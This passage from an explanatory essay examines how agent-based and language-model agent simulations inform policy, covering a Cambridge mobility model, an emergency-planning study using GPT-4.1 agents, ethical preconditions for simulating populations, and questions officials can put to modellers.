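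This requires less of a model than the scenario discovery described earlier, which also measures the share of sampled futures in which a policy fails. The simulation only has to be realistic enough for the failures it shows to be worth taking seriously. But the list of possible failures can always be extended, and a council with a limited budget cannot prepare for all of them, so it would still need to judge which are more likely. The list may also omit what actually happens, as Edmonds and ní Aodha concede, because a simulated city cannot fail in a way that its builders left out.

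### Models that people can argue with

Gilbert and colleagues say the main benefit of a policy model is often the understanding people gain from building and questioning it. They describe a simulation of Ethiopian farmers who decide whether to protect their soil from erosion. Its builder used it as an "interested amateur". The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggests inviting undergraduates to experts' discussions so that the experts have to explain the basics. A simple model can have the same effect, because people who would not question a colleague's assumptions will readily criticise a computer program's.

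The officials who tried the model in Ethiopia found it helpful for discussion, but said they had little freedom to innovate in their own work. They thought people further down the hierarchy needed such a tool more.

Grignard, Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of New Mobility Modes on a City*, built a model for this kind of discussion using GAMA, a software platform for agent-based modelling. They wanted people to be able to add a new form of transport quickly and see what changed, and they put this ahead of exact results. The agents choose how to travel with a rule simple enough to explain in a meeting:

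*S* = *w*ₚ·price + *w*ₜ·time + *w*_d·difficulty

*S* is the score of one way of travelling, and the agent picks the way with the highest score. Difficulty is the effort of a trip, such as walking to a stop and waiting. The weights *w* are negative or zero and differ between types of people. In an example by Grignard and colleagues, a college student has weights of −0.9 for price, −0.2 for time and −0.65 for difficulty, while a mid-career worker has weights of 0, −1 and −1. The first three rows of the table use their figures for an imaginary trip, and the last two rows add an invented robotaxi.

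| Way of travelling | Price | Time | Difficulty | Student's score | Worker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0 | 40 | 0.1 | −8.1 | −40.1 |
| Car | 8 | 10 | 0.2 | −9.3 | −10.2 |
| Bus | 1.5 | 20 | 0.5 | −5.7 | −20.5 |
| Robotaxi at a fare of 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.2 | −6.1 | −12.2 |
| Robotaxi at a fare of 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.2 | −5.2 | −12.2 |

Without a robotaxi, the student takes the bus and the worker drives. The student switches to the robotaxi once its fare falls below about 3.5, but the worker keeps driving at any fare. A bus company and a robotaxi operator could both follow this calculation and dispute its numbers.

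They might also notice that difficulty has too little effect. It accounts for only 0.3 of the student's 5.7 points for the bus, because time runs into the tens while difficulty stays below 1. Someone who uses a wheelchair or travels with two small children would need a far larger weight on difficulty, and anyone like that at the meeting would probably say so.

The researchers applied the model to a 14-acre site near Kendall Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In several workshops, participants used LEGO bricks on a table to change the density and use of the buildings, and the computer recalculated the traffic. Participants accepted the model despite its limits and valued seeing how one change affected others. They expected this to lead to better decisions than gut feeling or expert tools they could not understand.

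The participants' approval is evidence that the workshops were useful to them, but nobody tested whether the plans improved. The researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was also the partner chosen to redevelop the site. The host of a workshop decides which options participants can choose from, and a resident who opposed the whole development could not express that by moving a brick.

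Some researchers want residents to provide the material for the model itself. In *Coding Urban Intelligences* (September 2026), Gordon, Lees and colleagues imagined a digital twin of Boston's Fenway neighbourhood with AI agents. It would be based on community conversations, whereas most twins rely on sensors, and they suggest designing it to stay incomplete. Conversations could fill a gap, because a sensor can count people leaving a station at midnight but cannot record why others stay at home. The twin is only a proposal so far, and no residents have used it.

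One of its proposers, Eric Gordon, also leads a related project in another part of the city. Boston University's *A hyperlocal large language model (LLM) for community for community knowledge* (2026) describes a chatbot made with residents of the Talbot Norfolk Triangle in Dorchester. Its material includes emergency calls, city service requests and hours of community meetings. The chatbot answers questions about the neighbourhood but does not simulate anyone. Both projects face the difficulty that people who attend meetings are seldom typical of those who don't, so a twin built from their conversations could represent retired homeowners well but barely represent night-shift workers.

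### Sixteen months with emergency planners

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* gives the most detailed account of officials learning to use a simulation with language-model agents. From May 2024 to August 2025, researchers worked with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly with five of its members. The team usually planned by adjusting last year's arrangements and going over a map with the police. They knew about agent-based models but had never used one because they doubted that the models could capture the details they cared about.

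| Version | Agents | What it simulated | How the planners responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Rumours spreading online after a lockdown announcement | They doubted that anyone could check the results |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a graduation ceremony in a simplified stadium | They asked for real aisles, volunteers and disabled people |
| 3 | 3,000 | The same event in the real stadium layout | They used recordings to train volunteers |
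| 4 | About 13,000 | The event with students' families added | They found that it matched their experience |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Severe weather and bomb threats | They adopted two proposals and sent a third for review |

In the later versions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated the agents' intentions and messages, while ordinary rules moved the agents around the stadium. The planners were as responsible as the researchers for changing the subject from misinformation to a graduation ceremony after the first version. Misinformation worried the planners, but much of it spreads in private chats, so they had no observations to compare with the simulation. They could watch the graduation ceremony every year and compare it with the simulation.

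Mistakes in the early versions helped the planners work out what they needed. Nobody had mentioned wheelchair ramps or relatives when the researchers first asked, but the planners noticed what was missing once they saw a crowd of identical students walking at the same speed. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of the people there were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them.

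The researchers used the final version to measure how long 80% of the agents took to leave during severe weather. Moving volunteers made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time by 23%. One planner then suggested another exit, behind the stage, but dropped the idea when it saved less time in the simulation.

The planners adopted the two proposals they could carry out themselves. They changed their guidance so that volunteers would direct distant groups as well as nearby ones during a local threat, and they wrote different procedures for different emergencies. The exit, which had the largest simulated benefit, needed a formal feasibility review because it meant changing the building's infrastructure. The police would take command during a bomb threat, which also limited what the team could change.

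The researchers call the planners' growing confidence a "trust bootstrap". One planner said the simulation matched the 20 minutes people normally take to leave, which gave the team "some baseline trust" to explore emergencies. This match explains how officials came to use the model, but is weak evidence that the emergency results are right. An orderly exit probably depends mostly on the layout, the number of people and the rules for walking, while an evacuation during a bomb threat would also depend on fear and on whether people obeyed instructions, which the ceremony could not test. The researchers acknowledge that they observed only routine conditions and never measured whether the changes made anyone safer. They also did not compare their system with a conventional agent-based model, which might have found the same exit at much lower cost.

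A city would face the same gap with robotaxis. A model that reproduced today's rush hour would reassure planners that it represents the streets and current travellers well, but they might then place too much trust in its simulated response to a new service.

The study suggests that modelling is most likely to be worth the effort where officials can observe a recurring situation, have the power to change something about it, and can describe the results in practical terms. Its examples include staffing during regular transit disruptions. Planning where people will live in 2050 would not meet these conditions, but deciding where robotaxis should drop off passengers after a football match would, since the matches recur and the city controls the kerb.

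### Three preconditions

An accurate simulation of people can also harm them. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives the example of a simulated immigrant population, which one government might use to design better housing and health services and another to find the most effective way to deport people. The simulated square described earlier, in which hidden cameras suppress unrest, could similarly be used to help or harm people. Since nobody can count on good intentions or reliable validation, Luo and colleagues want three conditions met before simulations with language-model agents inform important decisions.

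First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Past data reflect past discrimination, and a simulation that reproduces that discrimination can make it look like a finding. For example, if a bus company has long neglected a poor district, records will show few bus trips there, and a model fitted to those records may suggest that residents don't want buses. Luo and colleagues recommend that developers check the results against what the community reports, collect calibration data with its members, and state what the model cannot represent. If developers can't do this, they should limit the model to other groups and say so prominently in the official record.

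The second condition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Luo and colleagues want affected people to help choose the scenarios, behavioural assumptions and outcomes before the model is built. They also want those people to get the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest the conclusions officials draw from them.

The third is accountability. The record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The commissioning body should not control the validation. Project Iceberg, for instance, has a state legislator and state officials among its co-authors, so under this rule their states would need someone else to validate it. People affected by a decision should have a defined way to challenge the simulation's role in it.

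Meeting these conditions takes time and money, and policymakers will still make a decision if a simulation fails to meet them. Gilbert and colleagues argue that it would be unethical not to model a policy change that is risky or expensive when the setting is complex. A council that decides about bus services without a model must still assume how many passengers robotaxis will attract. One official may make that assumption without writing it down, so nobody else can examine it.

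The cod fishery is the obvious case against assuming that a model is better than none, because a bad model there was given more weight than the people who were right. Edmonds and ní Aodha argue that knowing the limits of one's knowledge is sometimes better than having a false idea of the answer. Whether a model is better than none depends largely on whether people outside the modelling team can challenge it. Luo and colleagues' conditions are mostly about this.

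Some of the conditions are easy to meet. Naming who chose the scenarios takes a page, and an outside check costs little compared with a wrong decision about a transport network. Participation takes longer, though the evidence suggests that it need not take years. Silent Spread's builders involved a wide range of experts within a few months, and Gilbert and colleagues credit this with winning acceptance in a bitterly divided field. At the university, a planner asked about disabled people after seeing one demonstration. The question exposed a serious omission, even though Luo and colleagues consider feedback on a finished prototype insufficient. Disabled people might have found other omissions that the planner, an official, did not notice.

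Experts and farmers' organisations are also easier to bring together than residents who distrust the council, work two jobs or fear the immigration authorities, so full participation is hardest to arrange for the groups that the first condition protects. A reasonable compromise would be to require full participation whenever a model's results for a particular group could decide the policy, such as a subsidy for disabled passengers, and less when a model only compares traffic-light timings.

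Leaving a group out of a model can also mislead policymakers. If a report on robotaxis gives figures for every group except disabled residents, a busy councillor may assume that robotaxis won't affect them. A warning in the record would help, but the council would also need other evidence about that group alongside the model's figures, such as interviews or a small trial with accessible vehicles.

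Luo and colleagues wrote about language-model agents, but their conditions do not depend on that type of agent. The same questions apply to the conventional simulation of Los Angeles described earlier, which left out disability.

### What a decision-maker should ask for

Officials who receive a model seldom have time to study its code, but they can ask for four things before relying on the model. The table applies these to a hypothetical model that a city wants to use to set the conditions for a robotaxi permit.

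| Ask for | A useful answer | A reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's purpose | "We built it to compare limits on fleet size by their effect on traffic" | "It can answer any question about the city" |
| The rules | A document from which another team could rebuild the model | A video of simulated cars |
| The range of results | Every run, with the assumptions that would change the ranking of policies | One percentage |
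| Independent validation | A test by people whom neither the city nor the operator controls, on data that the builders did not use | "Experts found it realistic" |

Modellers have a standard format for describing a model's rules, called the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details). Ecologists developed it so that others could understand and rebuild their simulations. The overview gives the model's purpose, the kinds of agent and their attributes, and what happens in each step, in order. The design concepts include whether agents learn and where chance enters. The details give the starting conditions, input data and exact rules. An extension, ODD+D, adds questions about how the agents make decisions.

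Grignard and colleagues used the protocol to describe their Cambridge model. They explain that each step represents one minute, that traffic slows as a road fills, and that agents score their options by price, time and difficulty. However, their short description has no separate account of design concepts and gives weights only for the two example travellers, so another team could rebuild the general model but not the version that people used in the workshops.

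An ODD document makes a model easier to check but does not make it correct. Models with language-model agents need more documentation, including the full prompts and the exact version of the language model, because changing either can change the result. Luo and colleagues call on developers to also publish a report on who built the simulation, whom they consulted, who should interpret the results, and how officials have used it since, including its failures. Developers would have to keep this report up to date, which would help the next city notice when someone was reusing a model for a new purpose.

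A range is useful only if the official knows what produced it. Repeating a simulation with different random draws shows the effect of chance, but not what happens if people dislike sharing rides or the bus company cuts its timetable. The city in the example should ask the modellers to vary fares, sharing and bus services together, and to explain under what conditions a different fleet limit would work better than the one they recommend.

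An outside team cannot check simulated robotaxis against a service that does not exist yet, but it can look for errors in the code and replace doubtful assumptions with its own. Before the service starts, the city could also ask the modellers to predict its first six months, including the share of miles driven empty and the number of passengers leaving each bus route. It could then compare those predictions with the operator's records before deciding whether to allow a larger fleet.
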